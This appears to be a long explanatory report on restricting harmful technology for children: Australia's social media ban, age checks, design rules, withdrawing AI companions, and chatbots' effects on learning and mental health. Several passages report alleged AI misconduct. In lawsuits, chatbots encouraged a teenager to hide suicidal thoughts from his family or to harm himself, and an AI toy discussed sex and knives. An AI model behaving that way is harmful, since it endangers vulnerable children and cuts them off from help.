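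The $567 million is for treatment and prevention programmes. It is one of the few attempts so far at restoration, the last step of deploy-and-correct. It may help teenagers in New Mexico who are struggling now, but people who joined Facebook at 13 when it opened to the public were already in their thirties when the judge ruled.

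## Restricting a product after children have adopted it

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts, which no country had tried before. Scientists had not settled how much harm social media does, and the first of these platforms had reached teenagers about twenty years earlier. The law is the best available test of whether correction, the fourth step of deploy-and-correct, still works when most children already use the product.

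### What Australia's law covers

Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, considers that this rule covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Each company chooses its age assurance method, but eSafety has warned that simply asking users their age is not enough. The law originally fined companies up to A$49.5 million (US$35 million) for failing to comply. GMJ News' *Australia Tightens Social Media Enforcement With $99 Million Penalties* (2026) reports that Australia has since doubled the maximum to A$99 million. Children and parents face no penalty.

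A 14-year-old without an account can still watch YouTube, read public posts or borrow her brother's account. She can also message friends on WhatsApp, which eSafety has not listed as restricted. She cannot post or follow people under her own name, and the platform has less data about her to use in choosing what to show her. She also loses the protections that companies attach to teenagers' accounts, such as Instagram's private setting.

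### The first three months

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 just before the law took effect, and 408 of them again about three months later. They report that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using at least one restricted platform. The true share is probably higher, because they calculated their percentages from everyone they recruited, including 26 under-16s who had dropped out. Of the roughly 310 who remained, 295 (95%) had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 96% before the law.

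Most of the children still on restricted platforms simply used their own accounts (54% of 12- and 13-year-olds and 68% of 14- and 15-year-olds). In the younger group, 29% used someone else's account and 15% used a fake one. In the older group, 9% used someone else's account and 19% used a fake one. Only 2% to 3% used a virtual private network (VPN) or similar tool to hide their location.

To estimate the law's effect, Barnes and colleagues compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should be nearly alike except that the law applies to only one, so a sudden jump in use at the sixteenth birthday would suggest the law was working. They found no jump, but the comparison of daily use included only 49 adolescents on one side and 38 on the other. The margin of error ran from 83 percentage points in one direction to 92 in the other, which is compatible with almost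 any effect. Turning 16 also changes other things in Australia, such as whether teenagers can begin learning to drive.

The law may have had a modest effect, judging by the simple before-and-after figures. Daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over. If the younger group's use would otherwise have risen as much as the older group's, the law lowered it by 18 percentage points. That is a large assumption for groups of different ages, and use hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds. The participants also reported their own use, and two-thirds of them lived in one state.

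The evaluation by the regulator, eSafety, is larger. eSafety recruited a nationally representative sample of 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 before the law began, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its lead academic partner. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) covers the 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered a second survey in March or April.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | Three months after |
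|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Had used social media without their parents knowing (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About seven in ten children who had an account before the law still had one. TechSpot reports a similar result from a survey by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, in which 61% of 12- to 15-year-olds who had held accounts could still use at least one.

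About 13% of the children in eSafety's survey had lost every account, but roughly three-quarters of that group kept using the platforms without one. If other children did the same, even perfect enforcement of the rule on accounts would reduce use far less than it reduced the number of accounts.

eSafety had no comparison group, and it ran the first survey around the start of the summer holidays, so some of these changes may be seasonal. It scheduled further rounds for the middle and end of 2026. Barnes and colleagues also planned a one-year survey for December.

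Companies' counts of removed accounts make the restriction look more effective than surveys do. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by early December. Australia has about 2 million children aged 10 to 15, and eSafety's first survey implies that they were using about 700,000 accounts of their own on the two platforms. Many of the removed accounts were therefore probably dormant, duplicates or replacements for accounts removed earlier. By the three-month survey, the share of children with an Instagram account had fallen only from 21.6% to 19.3%.

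### Reducing use and improving wellbeing

eSafety found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, distress or wellbeing. It would be easy to conclude that keeping children off social media does not help them, but the survey could hardly have detected a benefit.

Suppose children's two wellbeing scores correlate at 0.7. At eSafety's strict 1% significance level, a survey of 803 children would reliably detect an average change of about 0.09 standard deviations. Only 13% of the children lost all their accounts, so they would have had to improve by about 0.7 standard deviations (0.09/0.13) to move the average that far. That is more than twice the effect of a typical psychological intervention. If only the 3% who also stopped using the platforms benefited, they would have had to improve by about three standard deviations, which is not credible for any policy.

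The law's main failure so far is that it has not reduced use. Researchers do not yet know whether a real reduction would improve wellbeing, but the average harm they have measured is modest, which suggests that the benefit for current users would be modest too.

The government has defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is reasonable in one respect, because an age limit that many teenagers break can still change what families consider normal. eSafety found that the share of children who thought those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allow. Vijayakumar's *Kids on social media more than two hours a day* describes an unpublished survey in which 39% of parents said the law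 had changed their view of when a child should first have an account. These shifts might matter most to parents who have not yet had to decide when to allow one.

### Children who have not started

Barnes and colleagues suggest that the law may most benefit children under about eight, because it could delay their first use instead of interrupting an established habit. There is some evidence that a later start is better. The Melbourne cohort study *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, for example, found the largest estimated risks at ages 12 and 13.

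*Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of New South Wales survey of 365 children aged 10 to 15, conducted in the weeks before the law took effect. About 70% had used social media, starting at age 11 on average. Children who had started one standard deviation later scored 1.23 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale and 0.93 points lower on a 24-point depression scale. Susanne Schweizer, one of the researchers, says in The Educator's *Earlier social media use linked to poorer teen mental health* that age of first use appeared to matter more than having an account.

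The evidence for that ranking is weak. Having an account was associated with anxiety scores 0.70 points higher per standard deviation, and the margins of error for the two estimates overlap. The analysis of starting age also seems to include about a hundred children who had never used social media, so part of the link with anxiety may reflect the difference between users and non-users. A single survey also can't show whether the anxiety or the early start came first. Anxious children may start earlier, or parents who allow an early start may differ in other ways.

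Age at first use and length of use are also hard to separate, as age and duration were for the Romanian adoptees. A 13-year-old who started at nine began younger than a classmate who started at 12, but she has also used the product for three more years. If the harm comes from total exposure, delaying the start helps only by reducing that total. If it comes from early exposure, removing a 14-year-old's account may come too late to help her much.

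Researchers will have to wait years to learn how the law affects children who never start using social media. A child who was eight in December 2025 will turn 16 in 2033, but the government must review the law within two years of its start, when that child will be ten. The youngest children in eSafety's evaluation were already ten when it began, an age at which many Australians have used social media. The government could therefore repeal the law after a disappointing review, before anyone has tested its most promising effect.

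### What makes late correction difficult

Social media is hard to remove partly because children use it to reach one another. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American university students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to leave while their friends stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, including themselves. The students were older than the children in Australia, but the result shows that people can keep using a product they would prefer nobody used.

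A ban that removed every child from a product could free them from the pressure to stay because their peers are there. If it removes only one child in eight, it mostly makes those children leave while their peers stay. One Australian teenager told eSafety, "It's unfair just because I follow the rules I miss out."

Users also form habits and expectations before the law comes in. In the survey by Bilston and colleagues, only about a quarter of social media users intended to stop when the law took effect, while 34% planned to continue without an account and 35% planned to get round the restrictions. Barnes and colleagues point out that visits to pornographic websites in Britain fell by 30% to 50% after age checks became compulsory there. Some of that fall may reflect people using VPNs, which also became much more popular. But pornography sites are probably easier to give up than social media,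 because people don't need them to make plans with friends.

The companies have little to gain from removing their users. At its 2025 rate of profit, Meta would earn enough to pay even a fine of A$99 million (about US$70 million) in about ten hours. eSafety blames the platforms for most of the law's early failure. Half of the children who had kept an account told eSafety that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, which supports that view, although a regulator also has an interest in blaming the companies it regulates.

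Better checks would help, but estimating age from faces will always misjudge many people near the limit. If a system's estimates vary around the true age with a standard deviation of two years, a cut-off of 16 would admit 40% of people aged fifteen and a half and wrongly reject 40% of those aged sixteen and a half. It would admit only 7% of 13-year-olds on one attempt, but 29% within five attempts if the attempts were independent. Raising the cut-off to 18 would keep out nearly nine in ten of the fifteen-and-a-half-year-olds, but also about 69% of 17-year-olds, even though they are entitled to an account. Checking official documents would be more accurate but would intrude more on everyone's privacy.

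These errors are already common. Of the children in eSafety's survey who had kept accounts, 18% said that an age check got their age wrong, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older. A 13-year-old who is classified as an adult also gets adult settings, so a weak check can leave her less protected than before.

Secrecy has a similar effect. Among social media users aged 10 to 12, the share whose parents did not know they used it rose from 35% to 49%. Some parents may have assumed that the law had worked. In either case, a child who has a frightening conversation with a stranger is less likely to get help from her parents if they think she is not online.

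Late restrictions also face legal challenges from people who have come to rely on the product. In November 2026 Australia's High Court heard two cases against the country's social media ban, one from the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney, and one from Reddit. Both challengers argue that the ban violates the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. Reddit's lawyer called it a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). The government's lawyer described it as a modest and justified limit.

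The case also shows that a child can outgrow a restriction before a court hears the challenge to it. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, reports that two 15-year-olds were among the plaintiffs but withdrew because they might have had to pay legal costs. By the time of the hearing, one of them, Noah Jones, was 16 and the law no longer applied to him.

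### Changing the design instead

California's new law on addictive features aims to change what children find when they log in. A 2024 state law restricts feeds that use a minor's personal data to choose posts, unless a parent consents. It also limits notifications at night and during school hours. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the 2024 law stand while the companies challenged it, but blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes by default.

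Changing the design avoids much of the peer problem because no child has to leave a product her friends still use. It can also reduce use, at least among adults. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual personalised one. These users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram, but they also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources.

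Whether this would protect children depends on how the harm works. Cutting use by a fifth would probably help if the harm grows with hours of use, but if it comes from seeing classmates' photographs at 12, a feed that ends after fifty photographs might change very little. The 2026 law is too new for anyone to have measured its own effects.

California also cannot avoid age assurance, since a 13-year-old whose account gives her age as 25 will still get the endless feed. A company could solve this by removing the features for everyone, but adults would then spend less time on its platform too. If companies chose to exclude under-16s instead, as the law allows, California would face Australia's problems.

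### When withdrawal causes harm

Some users are attached to the product itself, which makes removing it more painful. This is clearest with AI companions, because the user loses what feels like a particular friend.

Replika is an app in which each user creates one lasting companion. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered its maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Within days Luka stopped the companions from engaging in erotic role play, and many adult users complained that their companion had become cold or turned into someone else.

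Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined users' Reddit posts from before and after the change and found that negative posts, including those about users' mental health, became more common. People who felt that their companion had lost its identity were more likely to mourn it. In a separate survey, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. In March Luka restored the old version for people who had joined before February.

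These findings are good evidence of grief but provide little evidence about lasting injury. People who post on Reddit are probably more attached than the average user, and the researchers did not follow them for years. Most posters were presumably adults, and they lost a feature that no child should have had.

Reactions also vary. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down in September 2023, Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users. Some were almost indifferent, while others described the loss as a death. Some tried to recreate their companion on a different service, so closing one app may not end the relationship. A teenager who did the same might move to a service with fewer safeguards.

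Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 was a chance to measure these effects in minors, but nobody seems to have published such a study. The company gave less than a month's notice. It could have randomly assigned users to cut-off dates a few weeks apart and offered everyone the same short survey. Comparing users who had just lost access with those who still had it would have shown how much distress the loss caused, without letting anyone keep the product for long.

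Most distress of this kind probably passes, and temporary distress would seldom justify keeping a product that does permanent harm. The exception is a user already in crisis, because a suicide cannot be undone. This was the Berkeley professor's concern about Character.AI, and it is a reason to withdraw a companion carefully even when the case for doing so is strong.

### Phasing a service out

A company can begin by refusing new young users, which protects other children without taking the product away from those who already use it. It can then announce an end date and reduce daily use in steps, as Character.AI did. Doctors usually lower antidepressant doses gradually to limit withdrawal symptoms, but nobody has shown that a gradual approach works for AI companions or which schedule is best.

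Advance notice at least gives people time to prepare. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT without warning, then restored it for paying users within days after many of them complained. If it had announced the date, it could have learned who depended most on the model before removing it. A company withdrawing a child's companion could also tell the parents beforehand and arrange for a person to check on users who had talked about self-harm. The companion could encourage the child to contact a particular friend or relative, but the company would have to test this first because a long goodbye might deepen the attachment.

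Governments could phase out access by birth year. The Maldives did this with tobacco in November 2025, when it banned sales to anyone born in 2007 or later, including some people who were already adults. A similar rule for social media would let existing teenage users keep their accounts and stop younger children from opening them. If 13-year-olds were the youngest to keep their accounts, the rule would cover every child under 16 within three years. Most children would also wait alongside their classmates instead of leaving friends behind on the platform.

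Teenagers who kept their accounts would remain exposed to whatever harm the product does. If the average harm were modest, like the one researchers have measured for social media, three more years of exposure might be acceptable, especially if companies also had to make the design safer. If the harm were severe, or likely to become permanent within those three years, it would be better to remove the product from everyone at once and pay for the support current users would need.

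## AI chatbots used by children and teenagers

Australia restricted social media only after most children were using it, and chatbots have nearly reached that level of use in four years. Someone who had just turned 13 when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 is now 17, so nobody has yet gone from early adolescence to adulthood using a chatbot.

### Use by age and purpose

The newest American figures come from a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, described in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). It found that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. About a quarter of those aged 9 to 12 used one at least weekly, as did 47% of teenagers. In both groups, those who had used one the day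 before the survey spent about an hour with it that day.

The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 American pupils of the same ages and found that 90% had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The other survey found a lower overall figure, 65%, probably because it asked about free time and so missed some schoolwork. Nearly two-thirds of the pupils JED surveyed used chatbots for schoolwork and also for company or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

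Few young people seem devoted to chatbots. In research by the Youth AI Safety Institute, only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot". Only 4% of all respondents chose ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, while 32% of teenagers and 66% of younger children chose YouTube. Most users could therefore probably give up a chatbot more easily than social media. But a small minority may be strongly attached, and attachment seems more common among children who already have difficulties. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, compared with 50% of those with special educational needs or a health condition that needed professional help.

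### Companions and practice with other people

An AI companion is a chatbot that people design or use for a continuing personal relationship. Neugnot-Cerioli explains how a companion might hold back a teenager's social development. Adolescents learn partly from friction with their peers, such as arguments, embarrassment and rejection. When a friend reacts unexpectedly, a teenager has to revise her assumptions and try something else. A chatbot is always available and usually agreeable, so if she turns to it instead of her peers, she gets less of this practice. Her social skills then develop more slowly, and the gap could last if she doesn't make up the practice later.

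There is some evidence that companion chatbots attract the teenagers who most need social practice. Neugnot-Cerioli cites research by Kim and colleagues in which adolescents tended to prefer a chatbot that talked like a friend. This preference seemed stronger among those with poorer relationships and more stress.

The evidence that AI companions replace friends is much weaker. In 2025 Common Sense Media, the charity behind the Youth AI Safety Institute, surveyed about 1,000 American teenagers. Of those who used companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6% spent more time with companions. But a third had discussed something important with a companion instead of a person. Companions may therefore replace many serious conversations between friends, even if they take up little of the time friends spend together.

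Nobody has shown that such a loss weakens teenagers' social skills. The closest experiment, from 2025, involved adults. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 of them to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more ended the study lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness could have caused the heavier use.

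Companions might also improve social skills. In the Common Sense survey, 39% of companion users said they had applied in real life something they had practised with a companion. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed parents and specialists in child development real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters. Both groups thought age-appropriate chats could help users rehearse real relationships, but the specialists worried that a chatbot lacks the facial expressions and tone of voice that young people need to learn to read.

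Teenagers mention comfort most often. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions. Emotional support came up as a benefit in 27% of posts from teenagers' forums and 5% of posts from parents' forums. Teenagers wrote about becoming dependent in 19% of their posts. Teenagers who post on Reddit are not typical, and these figures measure what they choose to discuss rather than how common the experiences are.

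A chatbot may comfort young users in the moment and still harm them later. JED found that pupils who used AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Its head of research, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that the survey cannot show whether AI contributed to the distress or distressed pupils turned to AI. Shunsen Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice and found that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. The psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest the influence may run both ways.

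*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) suggests another way a companion could cause harm. Human friendships often cool or end, but a companion can continue indefinitely, and some adult users feel guilty about leaving theirs. A 13-year-old might keep up the relationship mainly to avoid that guilt. The paper calls its causal links speculative and offers them as hypotheses to test. The wider case that companions damage social development is also plausible but speculative, because nobody has followed young users long enough to know.

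### Homework without the effort

Researchers know much more about how chatbots affect schoolwork. The worry is that a pupil who gets answers from a chatbot hands in better work but learns less, because she no longer struggles with the problems herself. Over several years, she might fall behind in subjects that build on earlier lessons, or never learn to persist with a hard problem.

The best-known experiment took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of pupils practising mathematics. One group used a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version that gave hints teachers had helped design and avoided giving away the answer, and the third had only textbooks and notes. According to PsyPost, the trial involved about fifty classes in grades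 9 to 11 and four 90-minute sessions, which covered around 15% of the term's mathematics.

Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot earned practice grades 48% higher than those of the textbook group, and pupils who used the tutor version earned grades 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the tutor version largely avoided this loss. The random assignment makes this strong evidence that easy answers can reduce learning. The two chatbots are harder to compare with each other, because the researchers also gave the tutor version the correct solutions, so it made fewer mistakes. The exam followed soon after practice, so the trial did not measure whether the loss lasted.

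Other trials have found that AI helps students learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) combined 14 experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. One of the experiments covered 48 mathematics classes in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Their pupils scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than pupils in the other classes on a test taken without AI.

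*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports an exploratory trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils helped by an AI model designed for teaching solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with only human tutors. Google made the model and Eedi runs the mathematics platform, so both companies had an interest in a good result. Even so, an AI model that matched a human tutor would considerably benefit a child who has no tutor.

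Contractor and Reyes's own experiment suggests why results differ. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay, and let about half of them use AI. A week later, the students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it. The advantage seemed to last for those who had asked AI to explain ideas, but not for those who had it write the essay. But only 9% of the AI users, about seven people, relied on it purely to do the work, and they chose to use it that way.

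Better evidence on this point comes from experiments in which researchers steered learners towards explanations, notes or their own reasoning. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, the steered learners scored higher on a later test. In the other two, steering made no clear difference.

These trials mostly lasted a few hours or weeks and tested tools that researchers chose. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) instead followed 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months as they found AI for themselves. According to The Decoder, the share who said they used AI rose from almost zero to about 80%, with a large jump when the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models. The researchers compared each pupil's results before and after starting to use AI with those of pupils who had not yet started.

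| Outcome | Change after pupils started using AI |
|---|---|
| Homework scores | 18% higher |
| Time spent on homework | 30% lower (from 64 to 45 minutes) |
| Monthly exams without AI | 20% lower within six months |
| High-school and college entrance exams | 18% and 24% lower, with the full loss after about two years |

The main weakness is that pupils chose when to start. If a boy loses interest in school and begins using AI in the same month, the method will count the whole fall in his marks as an effect of AI. This is less of a concern because many pupils started when DeepSeek released its models, and they are unlikely to have all lost interest at once. Contractor and Reyes add that the loss was concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other pupils got the same scores. This fits the idea that the harm comes from skipping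 the effort, although fast finishers may also have cared less about school.

The fixed study time in the American experiment probably explains part of the contrast. Undergraduates who saved time on writing spent more time reading and searching, while many Chinese pupils finished early. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* points out that AI has been spreading through society while experts were carefully designing tools for education. A successful trial of an AI tutor is therefore weak evidence about the chatbot that the same pupils use at home.

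School attainment seems to be the only outcome of chatbot use that researchers have followed in minors for more than a year. It is also unusually easy to monitor because schools already hold exams without AI. In China, monthly exams showed a loss within six months, long before the full loss appeared in the entrance exams, so they would have been a good surrogate endpoint. Homework scores would have been a very poor one because they rose while exam scores fell, and chatbot companies are more likely to see students' homework than their exams.

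None of this shows that the harm is permanent. Adults can learn mathematics, and nobody has tested how well these pupils recover after they stop using AI for homework. But pupils take entrance exams at fixed ages, so one who catches up at 20 may already have missed the school or university she would have attended at 18.

### Talking toys and the youngest children

Some toys now also contain chatbots. The company Curio sells stuffed animals that use a language model to talk to children as young as three (Knox et al.). Reliable figures on how many children have such toys are scarce.

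Some faults in these toys are easy to find. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several and found that Kumma, a teddy bear made by the company FoloToy, would discuss sexual practices and say where to find knives and matches. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. Within weeks, FoloToy put the bear back on sale after what it described as a safety review. This quick correction could not show whether months of conversation with the bear affect how a child learns to talk.

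If a device keeps a small child occupied, her parents may talk to her less. Having fewer real exchanges could harm her language or emotional development, and the effects could last because infants' brains have evolved to rely on a responsive caregiver.

Studies of ordinary electronic toys and screens provide some evidence for the first link. In 2016 Anna Sosa recorded 26 parents playing with their babies, aged 10 to 16 months. Parents spoke about 40 words a minute with electronic toys, 56 with traditional toys and 67 with books. In 2024 Mary Brushe and colleagues reported on recordings from 220 Australian homes. At age three, each extra minute of screen time was associated with about seven fewer words from adults and one fewer exchange between adult and child. However, families with more screen time may have been busier or more tired, and so talked less anyway.

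A machine's ability to replace the lost exchanges probably depends on how well it responds. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues exposed nine-month-old American babies to Mandarin over 12 sessions. Babies who heard a live speaker kept the ability to tell certain Mandarin sounds apart, but those who watched or heard recordings did not. Sarah Roseberry and colleagues later found that two-year-olds learned new verbs over live video chat but not from a recorded video, which suggests a timely response matters more than physical presence. An AI toy can respond, so it may be less harmful than television.

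Conversational agents may help children aged three or older understand stories. In 2021 Ying Xu and colleagues reported that children aged three to six understood a story about as well when a conversational agent asked them questions as when an adult did. The children spoke more clearly to the agent, but their answers to the adult were longer, more varied and more relevant. The agent followed a script and the children used it only briefly, so the experiment shows a benefit for understanding a story but doesn't test whether an agent could replace a parent.

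The evidence that fewer exchanges with caregivers cause lasting harm comes mostly from children raised in Romanian institutions, whose deprivation was far more severe than any caused by a talking toy used for half an hour while a parent cooks. The case for caution is stronger for a baby who spends much of the day with a device, but no study seems to have followed such children.

### Deaths and slower changes

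Public concern has centred on suicides. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become intensely attached to one of its characters. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. A bill analysis from the California Legislature describes a Texas lawsuit over a 17-year-old boy with autism who became increasingly isolated as he grew attached to a chatbot. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to harm himself when his parents tried to limit his use.

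The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. According to a statement from the office of state legislator Buffy Wicks (2026), ChatGPT encouraged him to keep his thoughts from his family and mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

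The claims in these cases are allegations, and a settlement is not a finding of fault. Suicide also usually has several causes. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people a week, so some users would die by suicide even if chatbots never increased the risk. The cases are informative because they include a written record of the conversations, in which a reviewer can find dangerous replies and a developer can try to prevent similar ones.

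A gradual change leaves no single harmful reply to find. Every homework answer in the Chinese study may have been correct and polite. OECD's *Generative AI Use by Students Causes Significant Decline in Academic Performance* (2026), an August 2026 entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, appeared only after Strömberg and colleagues had measured the decline using 30 months of data. A company that relied on incident reports would have had no earlier warning.

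Parents also have difficulty noticing risks that develop gradually. Yu and colleagues found that parents tended to judge a conversation risky because of a single event, such as a mention of suicide or flirting, while specialists looked for patterns over time. In the Reddit posts that Berkane and colleagues analysed, parents raised sexual content as a risk about seven times as often as teenagers did. An explicit message stands out to a parent reading the chat, but a girl's account of a quarrel with her friend does not look alarming, even if she has stopped discussing such quarrels with anyone else.

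### What companies have changed

Most company safeguards address dangerous content or crises. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and turn off its memory. Parents may also receive an alert when OpenAI's reviewers think the teenager is in acute distress. A teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then notifies the parent. The controls also work only if a parent knows about them. Berkane and colleagues cite a survey in which only about a fifth of parents had talked with their child in the previous six months about appropriate AI use.

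OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the times of day it is active. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings, which adults can remove by proving their age. The system can identify children who give a false birth date without requiring everyone to prove their age. It cannot make the teenage version safe, and it can miss a child who uses the service like an adult.

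Companies also differ over whether to admit minors at all. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for them, while Google began in 2025 to let children under 13 use Gemini through accounts their parents manage. Yu and colleagues cite a report that Meta's internal guidelines allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed that passage after Reuters, which had obtained the leaked document, asked about it. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

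### California's Adam's Law

Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025 because he thought it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. On the same day he signed a milder one, LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which defines a companion chatbot broadly enough to include general assistants that can meet a user's social needs. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the law mainly requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, remind minors that they are talking to AI and should take breaks, and prevent sexually explicit material.

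Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) is named after Adam Raine. From 1 July 2027, it requires companies that let under-18s use their chatbots to apply certain default settings, which limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day and turn off notifications and memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Memory can be on by default for users aged 16 or over if the company adds effective safeguards.

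The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romance with a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering excessively, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. These rules would have changed the central features of the companion in the opening case, which remembered every conversation and continued the friendship the next evening.

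When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the text requires it to do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked, unless that might seriously endanger the child, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. This is less strict than Lecher's report that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. A company that knows a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of conversations with the chatbot must notify a parent if practicable. Giving companies a choice is reasonable because some children are in danger from their parents, but it means families can't count on an alert.

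Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The largest companies also need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032, and this exemption probably covers the makers of most specialised companion apps. Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue, but for emotional harm they must show serious distress.

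Legislators weakened the bill. Earlier versions required companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk to minors, allowed punitive damages and had the attorney general publish an annual report on the audits (CalMatters, 2026). The final text also seems to leave a gap, because its removal of the 2025 law's special duties towards minors should take effect in January 2027, six months before most of the new duties begin.

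| Safeguard | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | False birth dates | Children whom the software takes for adults |
| Crisis procedure | Dangerous replies to a user at immediate risk | Distress that the user never mentions |
| Two-hour daily limit | Very heavy use of one company's chatbots | Use of several companies' chatbots |
| Memory off by default | A relationship that builds from day to day | Reliance on separate conversations |
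| Limits on romance and flattery | Replies that encourage attachment | Attachment that forms anyway |

Adam's Law does little about schoolwork. A pupil who copies every answer in 45 minutes stays within the time limits, and the law does not name learning among the harms that companies must assess. It also does not require anyone to follow young users over time.

### Federal, European and other rules

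The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, the main American federal law for children online, requires a parent's consent before a service directed at children collects personal data from anyone under 13. It was written to protect children's privacy, not their development. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on young people. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced the following month, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

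Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This could cover a companion chatbot that manipulates children into continuing to use it, but a regulator would need evidence that significant harm is likely, and that evidence may take years to gather if the harm develops slowly. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with younger teenagers allowed if their parents agree.

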